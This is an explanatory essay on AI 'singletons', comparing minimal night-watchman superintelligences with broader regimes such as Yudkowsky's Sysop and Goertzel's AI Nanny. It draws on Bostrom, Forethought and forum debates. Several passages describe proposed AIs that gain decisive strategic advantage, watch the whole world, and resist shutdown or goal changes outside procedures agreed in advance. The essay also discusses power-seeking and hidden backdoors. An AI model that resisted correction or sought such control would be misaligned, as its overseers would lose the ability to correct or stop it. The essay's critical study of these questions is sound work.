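# Minimal and maximal singletons: how much an unchallenged AI would need to control

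## What a singleton is and how far its rule can reach

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose position nobody inside or outside that order can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word into discussions of the long-term future in the late 1990s, borrowing it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. It is now common in writing about artificial intelligence, because an AI far more capable than people, or a small group in control of one, might be able to gain and keep such a position.

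Much of that writing asks how a singleton could come about, not what it would have to do once in place. It might only stop anyone from building a rival AI and prevent anything that could destroy civilization, leaving schools, taxes, courts and religion to whoever ran them before. Or it might govern all of these itself. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the narrow version would be enough to keep a singleton in power, whether it would stay narrow, and whether any single power would last. This section first defines a singleton, because on one reading the narrow version does not qualify.

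### Bostrom's definition

In a mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He said that it need not have one mind, since it could contain many independent ones, and that the idea had more to do with efficiency on a global scale. He left open what the efficiency would be for. One example he offered was letting humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion, a modest-sounding goal that could still take a lot of policing.

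A few years later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach.

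According to Bostrom, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Some of his examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense.

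A moral code could also create a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can monitor each other well enough to enforce it, outsiders are worse off staying out, so they join until everyone follows the code. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code were prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards goals. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, similarly requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

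A world government, then, is one type of singleton among many. What they all share, on Bostrom's account, is the ability to solve global coordination problems, meaning situations in which parties who each act sensibly on their own end up somewhere that all of them would have paid to avoid. He has in mind arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, and a race to colonize space that burns up resources in the scramble. He also includes the case where one state or clique gains a decisive technology and uses it against everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere dreadful. (He lists drawbacks too, the plainest being that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it.)

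Some of these problems would take much more governing than others. To end an arms race, a singleton would have to monitor weapons and the means of making them. To redirect evolution, it would have to change which kinds of people and machines prosper. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) mentions separate tax codes for different kinds of agent as one way to do this. A singleton able to solve all of these problems might still take on only some of them.

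### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence (usually abbreviated ASI, for artificial superintelligence) as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination, and that it could then form a singleton.

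Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that the leader must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A slight edge would not be enough, because many of the problems involved in predicting rivals and their surroundings get harder so fast as the number of variables grows that extra computing power brings only small gains. Takahashi concludes that the leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the lead required also depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require much more than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

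There is no clean historical example. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) opened a discussion of the idea for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One member, Joshua Fox, proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice overthrew large empires. Others replied that European diseases had contributed heavily to the conquests and that many local rebels had joined the invaders. Fox also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world had it used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another member doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, because it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A few atomic bombs can do terrible damage without giving the attacker control, since the opponent may still be able to fight.

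The holder of an advantage of this kind can use it to build a singleton, and the resulting order could be quite limited. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy in which the holder would forcibly stop all other AI programs. In return, it would guarantee other states noninterference and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them.

### Scope and capacity

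Most of the later disputes depend on the distinction between a regime's *scope* and its *capacity*. Its scope is the range of matters on which it actually makes and enforces decisions. Its capacity is what it could observe and enforce if it chose to. A regime with the capacity to control everything can choose a scope of almost nothing, as when it promises not to interfere even though it could.

Political scientists make a similar distinction for ordinary states. Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) plots countries by the scope of their functions and the strength of their institutions. Scope ranges from defence, law and order and property rights to industrial policy and the allocation of credit. Strength is how well the state can enforce its rules and carry out its functions. Scope has grown greatly since the start of the twentieth century, when most developed countries collected less than 10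 percent of national income in revenue. By Fukuyama's figures, the average welfare state in continental Europe later collected about 50 percent. Strength has not changed in step with scope. Fukuyama places the United States at fairly limited scope and high strength. He places the Soviet Union at very broad scope, but its black market and corruption showed in retrospect that it had been weaker at enforcement than outsiders believed.

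Fukuyama's "strength" is close to capacity but narrower. It describes how well a state does a given job, while capacity also includes jobs that a regime has never attempted. Fukuyama also observes that a state's ability varies from one function to the next. Many governments are good at jailing journalists but bad at registering businesses. A singleton's abilities could be just as uneven. It might detect every large computing cluster on Earth but have no way to assess anyone's income.

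Bostrom allows that a singleton could have great power but use it narrowly. In *What is a Singleton?*, he suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be virtually undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise not interfering. He warns against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers, though he grants that some singletons would. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he describes a "rather minimalist structure" that could permit novelty and experiment because it "would retain the capacity to intervene at a later stage" if some development turned malignant. A singleton without that capacity would have more reason to forbid things early.

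*A nightwatchman on every probe*, by the research organization Forethought, takes the combination of few rules and strong enforcement about as far as it can go. It proposes that every inhabited star system should have an unchallengeable system of governance that can enforce a universal code with complete reliability. The code has only a few parts: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale.

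*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, describes an aim called conditional stabilization, which means having the ability to establish a singleton, or a regime of intensive global surveillance, in case the world turns out to need one. A world that only had this ability would not yet be a singleton, because no agency would be at the top of it.

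### Whether unused power counts

A regime that only blocks rivals has the power to prevent threats to its supremacy. It less obviously has effective control over major features of its domain, since it collects no taxes and draws no borders.

Bostrom's wording favours counting a regime as a singleton if it could do these things, even if it doesn't. He defines both of the singleton's powers as abilities, and one of his examples is a nearly invisible superintelligence, which would be an odd choice if a singleton had to govern actively. The *Singleton* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a site where much of this discussion has taken place, likewise describes an agency "capable of exerting effective control" that need not micromanage everything in its domain. If "control" means what a regime does from day to day, a regime that only keeps everyone else away from the most powerful technology fails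 the test, unless doing so already counts as control over a major feature of the world. The argument that it does seems fair, but it stretches a definition whose own examples are taxes and territory.

A regime that could not tax anyone even if it tried differs from one that chooses not to. Diego Caleiro suggested in Grace's reading group that a singleton might be a specialist, able only to check abrupt changes in the course of evolution, and that this would still serve the purpose for which Bostrom introduced the idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. A third member, Sebastian Hagen, took the term to mean an entity that has gained and keeps ultimate power in society, regardless of how much of that power it uses. Hagen's definition covers a regime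 that has ultimate power but refrains from using it, but it doesn't support counting Caleiro's specialist, which has little power to use.

Regimes that can only block rivals may also be hard to find. To stop a determined state from building a rival, a regime must be able to overcome that state's resistance, and a regime that can do that can presumably demand other things. Joseph Priestley argued this in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies: a power that can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last. The inference is imperfect, because a regime with enough force to seize a treasury may lack the records and officials to run an income tax. On what looks like the best-supported reading of the definition, a regime that only blocks rivals is a singleton if it could do much more, and a doubtful case if it could not.

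Priestley's remark comes from a long argument over whether unused power matters morally, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out. On one view of liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. By that standard, slaves whose easygoing master leaves them alone have some freedom, and a colony that wins independence from a neglectful empire loses freedom if its new government passes more laws than the old one did. Philosophical republicans find these conclusions absurd. Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of their view, holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", so the slaves are unfree however lenient their master is.

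Critics reply that this is an obscure way of talking about how secure people are from interference. Republicans answer that a very kind master could make his slaves secure and would still be their master. But few republicans can base their whole account on capacity either, as the encyclopedia shows with its next example, a community whose rules regulate life down to the smallest detail, always by publicly known and non-arbitrary procedures. Most people would not want to live there, even though nobody there is at anyone's mercy.

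A singleton with narrow scope spares people from interference, but it still dominates them if it has the capacity to widen that scope at will. Some outside control over its power would help with this. Republican theorists disagree about what such control requires. Some ask for effective rules that everyone knows and that would hold up under changed circumstances, while others ask for control by the people affected. A democratic world republic could in principle satisfy either demand. A machine able to defeat every internal threat to its supremacy is a harder case, because it might classify its subjects' attempt to restrain it as one of those threats.

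### Five cases

The table shows who would make each of five decisions under three singletons of different scope. A minimal singleton blocks only rival superintelligences and threats to civilization or to itself. A maximal one decides or can overrule human affairs of every kind. The intermediate one, which is one of many possible, does what the minimal one does and also keeps the peace between states and settles cross-border disputes.

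| Case | Minimal singleton | Intermediate singleton | Maximal singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret attempt to build a rival superintelligence | The singleton | The singleton | The singleton |
| An engineered pathogen | The singleton if the pathogen could threaten civilization; otherwise national authorities | The singleton if it could spread across borders; otherwise national authorities | The singleton |
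| An invasion | The states involved, unless the war endangers civilization or the regime | The singleton | The singleton |
| A tax dispute | National tax offices and courts | National courts, or the singleton if two states both claim the tax | The singleton, or courts that it can overrule |
| A marriage law | National or local legislatures | National or local legislatures | The singleton, or a legislature that it can overrule |

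Every singleton has to prevent rival superintelligences, because a regime that let one appear would soon have an equal or a superior and would stop being a singleton. What else it controls is open to choice, and "minimal" and "maximal" name the ends of that range. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes two futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark that lie close to those ends. In one, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent another superintelligence. In the other, a "benevolent dictator" AI runs society under strict rules. Most proposals fall somewhere between. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, for instance, proposes slightly more than the minimum, with an ASI that would stop invasions and large-scale bioterror as well as rival ASIs but leave one-off murders to national police.

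The range also simplifies matters by treating control as a single scale. The definition allows a regime to dictate marriage law everywhere while ignoring border wars that pose no danger to it.

Scope and capacity are hardest to tell apart in the case of the marriage law. A maximal singleton might leave marriage to parliaments but keep a veto. A minimal singleton with great capacity could also strike down a marriage law if it ever decided to. The difference is that the maximal singleton treats marriage as within its scope, so it reviews such laws and a parliament needs its consent, given openly or by silence. In practice the distinction could blur, because a parliament that fears a veto may write the law it thinks the regime would want. The regime would then be shaping marriage without having ruled on it.

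## The case for a regime that only keeps the peace

Supporters of narrow rule think a singleton could prevent the worst disasters by forbidding a few kinds of action, without running anything else. Bostrom's nearly invisible superintelligence is an early example of such a regime.

Bostrom also gives a reason to leave most government to others. A badly run country today comes under pressure from its neighbours, who may overtake it, attract its people, supply it with technology, inspire its reformers or invade it. A singleton that governed everything badly would face no such pressure. He therefore suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. A regime that only kept the peace would have that variety from the start, though it would lose invasion as a remedy for bad government because it would prevent invasions.

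Tegmark's gatekeeper AI, which only blocks rival superintelligences, would presumably not intervene in a war or a plague. Yet this single rule has a large effect. In Conn's summary, the gatekeeper's world has plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied". In "1984", another of Tegmark's futures, a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently stops progress towards superintelligence. People under the gatekeeper might have far more freedom in daily life than people in "1984", but they would face the same limit on technology.

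### Few rules and complete reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, arrived at a longer list of rules by asking what happens when many powerful communities live side by side with no authority above them. His example came from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become software and live in self-governing computers called polises. The polises are at peace, apparently because everyone is free, rich and immortal. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can conquer everyone else, and with enough communities an aggressor will appear sooner or later. If defence is easier, a cruel ruling class can create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside can get in to stop it.

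Better shields therefore don't solve the problem. Yudkowsky thought a friendly superintelligence would probably put a single authority underneath all the communities. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator of a computer network. It would be a superintelligent AI acting as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, which he described as a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." People could ask it for almost anything, including superintelligence of their own. It would refuse to kill someone for them, to give them more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or to upgrade another person against that person's will.

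The Sysop could stay invisible to anyone who disliked feeling interfered with. Such a person could do anything with the matter they controlled until they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, when they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an omnipotent system need not meddle. The Sysop has a narrow scope but total capacity. To send that error message, it must be able to check what people do with matter before they finish doing it.

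The Sysop's rules are less modest than they look. Yudkowsky imagined it offering each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with an equal share of the Solar System. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, he suggested requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum amount of computing power or other resources. These rules govern property and having children, which a minimal singleton would normally leave to others. But a regime that opens up enormous new resources can hardly avoid making rules about property, because somebody has to decide who owns the resources.

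Yudkowsky did not think programmers should build the Sysop's rules in directly. The AI would have to work out whether such a regime was a good idea. If someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the torturer was a real danger, his reason for it would no longer hold. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a beneficial superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more.

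In August 2026 Forethought used an argument similar to the one about the deck of cards to support its proposal for a nightwatchman in every star system. Each system might have only a tiny chance of going badly wrong, but there could be enormously many systems. If *n* communities each independently have a probability *p* of producing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. With ten million communities and a one-in-a-million risk for each, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is about 1 in 22,000.

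This arithmetic favours a short list of prohibitions, because it matters only for acts so terrible that a single case is a catastrophe. A foolish tax code in one community out of ten million doesn't qualify. The disaster also has to be physically possible. One danger that worries Forethought is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. On Earth, the argument is weaker for states, since there are only about two hundred, than for engineered pathogens, if billions of people could one day make them.

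### Nozick's night-watchman state

The term "night watchman" comes from political philosophy. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle used it in the 1860s to mock liberals who wanted the state to only guard property. Robert Nozick later defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His minimal state protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts, but provides no schools or pensions. Nozick argued that a state that did more would violate people's rights.

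Even this state claims a monopoly on force. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* justifies the monopoly on practical grounds, since a militia strong enough to resist the state could stop it from protecting anyone. Nozick's own argument starts with people who have no government and pay private agencies to protect them. One agency would come to dominate each territory, because protection is worth little if a rival agency can defeat yours. The dominant agency would then forbid outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considered unreliable, since they might punish the innocent. It would owe the outsiders compensation for taking away their means of enforcing their own rights, and by compensating them with protection it would become a state.

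Both reasons apply to a superintelligence, since a rival AI might overpower it or use force against people by standards that nobody has checked. Nozick's condition seems to apply too, so a watchman that takes away a country's ability to defend itself would owe that country at least as much security as its weapons provided. But people who dislike a singleton can't move away from it, as citizens of a night-watchman state can, and this counts against the watchman.

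### The night-watchman ASI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's idea to the world as a whole, so that the parties under protection are mainly countries. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after spending a week at Forethought on the question of what people should do with AI if they manage to align it, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims they intend. (Forethought did not endorse the answer.)

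The researcher imagined a situation in which several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build the first superintelligence, and their conflict is escalating to the point where war is possible. In this scenario, people still make most important decisions without much help from AI, but within a year or two machines will far exceed them. Researchers have more or less learned how to align AI. A watchman could then be the centrepiece of an American-Chinese treaty to avoid an all-out race, though versions of the plan could also work in other circumstances.

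Solving alignment would not make this world safe, because an AI that does what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants the wrong thing. If many people have powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If only a few governments have it, those that are behind may do something drastic, perhaps even start a nuclear war, to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The proposal therefore has to deal with both terrorists and great powers.

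The watchman would stop invasions, bioterror, rival ASIs and other catastrophes such as genocide. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the founders had agreed in advance. It would also have to watch the world closely enough to notice threats. The researcher expects armies to be easy to detect and pathogens a little harder. The post adds duties well beyond a watchman's usual work, such as blocking premature claims to outer space.

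Suppose the watchman sees Russia preparing to attack Poland. It first tells Russia that the attack will fail because the watchman is far stronger. A rational government would then back down. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. The researcher hopes the warning will usually be enough, but Russia will believe it only if the watchman really could disarm one of the largest armies in the world. The powers that build the watchman might have to give it forces and resources of its own at the beginning.

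Rival AIs are the greatest threat to the watchman's position. The watchman could block any training run that might produce one, or it could allow the run and audit the result to make sure the new system won't do anything the watchman would want to prevent. An audit might require extensive oversight of the whole training process. A new superintelligence of comparable power would be acceptable if it were aligned to the watchman.

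Countries will still want to build powerful AI. Tegmark's gatekeeper would forbid it above a fixed level, while the night watchman would keep improving itself or building stronger aligned successors. Whether a rival is dangerous depends on the watchman's own strength, so as the watchman improves, it can safely permit systems that it would once have had to stop, provided they stay some distance below its own level. This avoids the permanent stagnation of the gatekeeper's world, but the watchman has to preserve its goals through every round of self-improvement.

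The night watchman also has to pay for its improvements. The researcher is largely undecided about how, but suggests letting it earn resources by taking part ethically in the world economy. It would be an odd competitor, because it would own the most capable AI in the world and decide how capable its competitors' AI could be.

### Protection and lock-in

The post claims that some version of the watchman would win broad support from the major powers and protect humanity in the short run without settling anything important about the long-term future. The claim about protection follows fairly directly from the assumptions. If by far the most capable AI in the world wanted peace and made sure it stayed ahead, it could probably keep the peace. It might also make the race less frightening, since a losing country has less to fear if the strongest AI will answer to neither side.

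Several readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* objected to its assumptions. One called a solution to alignment a massive thing to assume. Another pointed to emergent misalignment, the experimental finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated areas. This reader concluded that any watchman would probably have many values besides those of a good watchman, and that the signatories could not trust it to be politically neutral. The experiments don't establish that conclusion for a future system built by better methods, but they give a reason to doubt that training an AI on a short list of duties will produce one that cares about nothing else.

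Even a peacekeeper that worked perfectly might miss some dangers. One reader noted that a superintelligence under one country's control could try to disrupt another country's culture through propaganda. The peacekeeper could forbid this, but it would then have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, which is much harder than recognizing a tank. The same reader worried that people might gradually lose power to AI systems even in a world at peace, though peace might help a little by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically.

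The researcher thinks a watchman would avoid *lock-in*, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before, because its role is so limited. For example, it would not decide how to divide up the universe. Carelessly drafted instructions could still lock something in. If they named the United States and China, those countries might keep a special role long after they had ceased to matter. Rose Hadshar compared this to living today under an old treaty that gave significant power to the Vatican.

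Forethought, by contrast, calls its own, similar proposal a lock-in event. It defends the proposal by arguing that this may be close to the minimum lock-in that avoids catastrophe. It also suggests that its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

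Forethought's description seems more accurate for both proposals. The night-watchman ASI leaves open who will own the stars, what laws countries will have and whether they will form a world government. But it settles who holds the strongest force, possibly for good, because every major power would have to agree to retire it. One reader went further and thought people should regard handing all power to a single machine as a form of mass disempowerment, however gently the machine behaved.

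The researcher answers that the watchman is a transitional stage. Countries could use the quiet period to settle larger questions with the help of AI advisers far wiser than anyone now alive. They might choose to form a world government, much as the American states did, and the watchman would allow this as long as nobody coerced them. Wiblin, summarizing his interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes a similar aim called "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something truly good, even though nobody yet knows what that is. MacAskill distrusts direct attempts at utopia because philosophers' utopias quickly come to look dystopian. He also thinks that fixing obvious problems one at a time could miss a threat to humanity's existence. A watchman would be one way to guard against such threats while people decided what future they wanted.

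### Divided and weaker watchmen

Countries may refuse to trust one all-powerful AI, or be unable to build one that deserves trust. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* therefore sketches several variants, most of which divide or reduce the watchman's power.

Separate systems could each handle one threat, with one guarding against biological weapons, another preventing the release of unsafe AI, and another negotiating between countries to avert war. Alternatively, the founders could divide the work by function, as the United States divides its federal government into branches, so that no single system could both choose a target and strike it. One system would decide what was needed to keep the peace, another would check that the decision fell within the mandate, and a third would carry it out.

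In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler recommends a similar division for consequential uses of AI in general. He argues for "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and implement, over single opaque agents. After writing the post, the researcher learned that Drexler and David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, had been thinking about a very similar proposal in 2022 under nearly the same name. One reader also saw a similarity to the "security services" in Drexler's earlier report on AI services.

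If the United States and China could not agree on one system, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman the rest of the world. The post acknowledges that if China moved against Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop it while the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one. Unless the two had a reliable way to settle such disputes, neither would be supreme, so the arrangement would not be a singleton. It would be closer to the present balance of power, but with faster and more intelligent guards.

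A watchman without weapons could rely on diplomacy. It might be very persuasive, and countries would give up less by accepting it. But it could not stop a government that decided to invade anyway, so it would not be a singleton. A group of watchmen with separate territories, which one reader preferred, would not be a singleton either, because there would be several supreme powers. It would restore the freedom to leave, since people could move to the territory whose watchman suited them, and a mistake by one watchman would not affect everyone.

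The most conventional variant is a treaty under which the major powers build stronger AI gradually and let one another verify how they train it. The researcher recommends this for a world in which progress is slower and nobody fully trusts AI to be aligned. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also relies on agreement between governments. In this detailed scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready. A watchman could still follow a slowdown, and according to Forethought, a supplement to the same scenario suggests that space probes should carry one.

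### Whether the great powers would agree

A singleton created by treaty needs the consent of the countries it will disarm. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes getting that consent in two steps. The major powers would first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, like the specifications AI companies write for their models. They would then build the watchman transparently enough for each power to confirm that it had learned those duties and had no hidden backdoor. The researcher thinks something about half as good as this is realistic, with the powers mostly but not entirely trusting the process.

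One reader doubted that any major nation would give up the right to invade as a last resort. The reader argued that world leaders do not like to lose power, even to prevent a rogue superintelligence, and that the post's additional duties would make the arrangement even harder to accept.

The post's response to such doubts is the example of the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about substance, such as the future of the slave trade, and about procedure, such as whether large and small states should have equal representation. They compromised because union was strongly in their common interest, and many possible compromises were better for them than no union. The researcher expects the great powers to see a peacekeeper the same way during a dangerous race, and expects AI to help them find acceptable terms.

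The comparison shows that governments that guard their power can still create a common authority when they fear the alternative. But the American states had recently fought a war on the same side, and they kept their militias. The new federal government started with a very small army and took generations to gain much of its power over the states. A night watchman would have to be stronger than every national army almost from the start. The Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, but a watchman that started work without the consent of a nuclear power could provoke the war it exists to prevent. The delegates also secured their agreement partly by leaving slavery in place, and the dispute over slavery later led to civil war.

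Taiwan could be a similar sticking point for a watchman. The researcher would prefer a watchman that prevented a Chinese invasion, but accepts that China might not join without an explicit exception for Taiwan. Both great powers could then sign, but the people of Taiwan would be left without protection against invasion. The agreement would have broad support only among the governments whose support the project needed.

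Another reader raised a problem that compromise over particular territories would not solve. Countries now negotiate knowing they could go to war if talks fail, and what each expects from a war affects what it will accept. If a watchman forbids war, something else has to happen when talks fail. On Earth, the obvious default is that everyone keeps what they own. Nobody yet owns the resources of space, so the watchman's founders would have to choose a default there, and any default will favour some countries over others. A country that expected to do better without the watchman could refuse to join. Large enough gains from peace might still make a deal possible, but the founders would have to settle some of the hard questions that the proposal is meant to leave for later.

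A different reader wondered what a superintelligence would add to ordinary diplomacy. States can already make strong commitments, such as agreeing to attack anyone who breaks a rule, and the reader suspected that they rarely do so because they don't know what they want to commit to. Powerful parties have also seldom deferred to impartial judges, although suitable people existed. The reader saw more promise in impartial enforcement by a force that would not use its weapons or surveillance for other purposes. If that is the main advantage, the great powers' consent depends mostly on whether engineers can prove to suspicious governments that the superintelligence will only enforce what they agreed to.

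People who have worked on related plans disagree about whether such cooperation is still possible. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, also from 2022, assumed that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he now thinks the opportunity for this has passed, partly because of China's efforts to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. The AI Futures Project considers the American-Chinese agreement it proposes plausible enough to aim for.

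A government's willingness to sign would probably depend on whether it expected to win the race. One that expected to lose would have good reason to accept a neutral watchman, while one that expected to win would be giving up a chance to dominate the world. A reader of the post, who had developed a similar idea called Guardian AI, thought a watchman could appear in two ways. A coalition could create it, with every member tempted to cheat and all watching one another, or a country with a temporary decisive advantage could launch it alone. A watchman launched by one country might keep the peace just as well, but the other countries would have had no part in writing its duties and no chance to inspect it before it took away their power to resist.

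## The case for governing more than security

Even a perfect night-watchman singleton would leave disease, poverty and bad government to whoever had been dealing with them before. Some writers want a singleton to care for people as well as protect them, and others think it must manage the economy just to survive. In the broadest version, an AI runs all of society.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would watch over humanity for a limited time and then go away. He expected technology to lead to a singularity, a stage at which machines so far exceed human intelligence that nobody can foresee the result. He wanted to delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

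The nanny would be more intelligent than people by roughly the margin that separates people from apes. (Goertzel considers this mild, though the same margin has put the survival of the apes in human hands.) It would have access to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would control a massive force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its designers would give it an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. It would have to:

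- avoid changing its programmed goals;
- avoid changing its own general intelligence rapidly;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
- stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
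- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Ending disease and scarcity would take the nanny well beyond a watchman's work, into medicine, farming, housing and manufacturing. Each extra goal would also add to the inventions the nanny might forbid, because it would block anything that could stop it from achieving any of its goals. A watchman blocks only inventions that threaten the peace or its own position.

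Goertzel builds his case on five premises. Nobody can practically halt technological progress. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. People also become less able to monitor what others are developing and stop it in time. An AI nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably bring about a good singularity. Finally, a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. He regards the first four premises as likely but uncertain, and the last as a value judgement.

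None of these premises involves disease or scarcity, so they would support a night watchman with a time limit equally well. Goertzel's reply to people who don't want to wait shows why the nanny has wider duties. If researchers learned how to create a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180 for the nanny to step down. Goertzel recommends patience in that case, because under a nanny that worked well nobody would die in the meantime and life would be pretty good.

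A regime that holds back technology also holds back the cures that technology would have brought, so it has some duty to supply them itself. This duty resembles Nozick's condition that a state must compensate people for the means of protection it takes away. It is probably the best argument for making such a guardian responsible for welfare, though it applies less to a watchman that lets others' technology advance as long as it stays safely behind the watchman's own.

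### Objections to the nanny

In 2011, Goertzel thought a determined effort could produce an AI nanny in a couple of decades, and he compared the task to the Manhattan Project. He expected surveillance technology to improve quickly whether or not anyone wanted a nanny. He accepted that installing one would require something like a world government. Either one party would have to impose it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more than they did then.

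The AI's builders might also secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel answers that other people would suspect this and might capture and torture the builders to get the password that controls it, so the builders would have good reason not to create one. But the suspicion would put builders in danger even if they had not created a password. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, would help more because outsiders could check the work.

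Other critics asked why the nanny would not turn into a tyrant. Goertzel replies that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that almost any goal-directed AI will seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to an AI that must compete with rough equals to survive, and the nanny would have no equals. That answer is incomplete, because resources help with almost any goal even without competition, so a nanny told to abolish scarcity might still seek control of a great deal.

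Goertzel admits that he has no perfect way to specify the nanny's goals. The nanny is supposed to listen when people say it has misunderstood them, but it could misunderstand that instruction too. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody could discover a fatal flaw in the whole approach soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, AI risk researchers at the Singularity Institute, objected that building a safe nanny might require most of the work needed to build a fully benevolent AI. Its designers would still have to state the right goals, make sure the machine understood them as intended, and trust it with the world. Goertzel finds it implausible that the two tasks are equally hard, because a fully benevolent superintelligence would have to keep its values while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent,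 and the nanny would mostly avoid such redesign.

Both positions could be right, since the nanny removes one very difficult problem and leaves several others. The objection is more serious for a nanny than for a watchman because a nanny has wider duties. For instance, it would need to understand well what counts as an involuntary death and what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of.

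Goertzel also expected programmers to write the nanny's goals explicitly into its design, as in his own OpenCog project. He conceded that giving an AI these goals might be much harder if its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading AI systems are closer to that harder case, because they acquire their behaviour through training and their developers only partly understand how they work.

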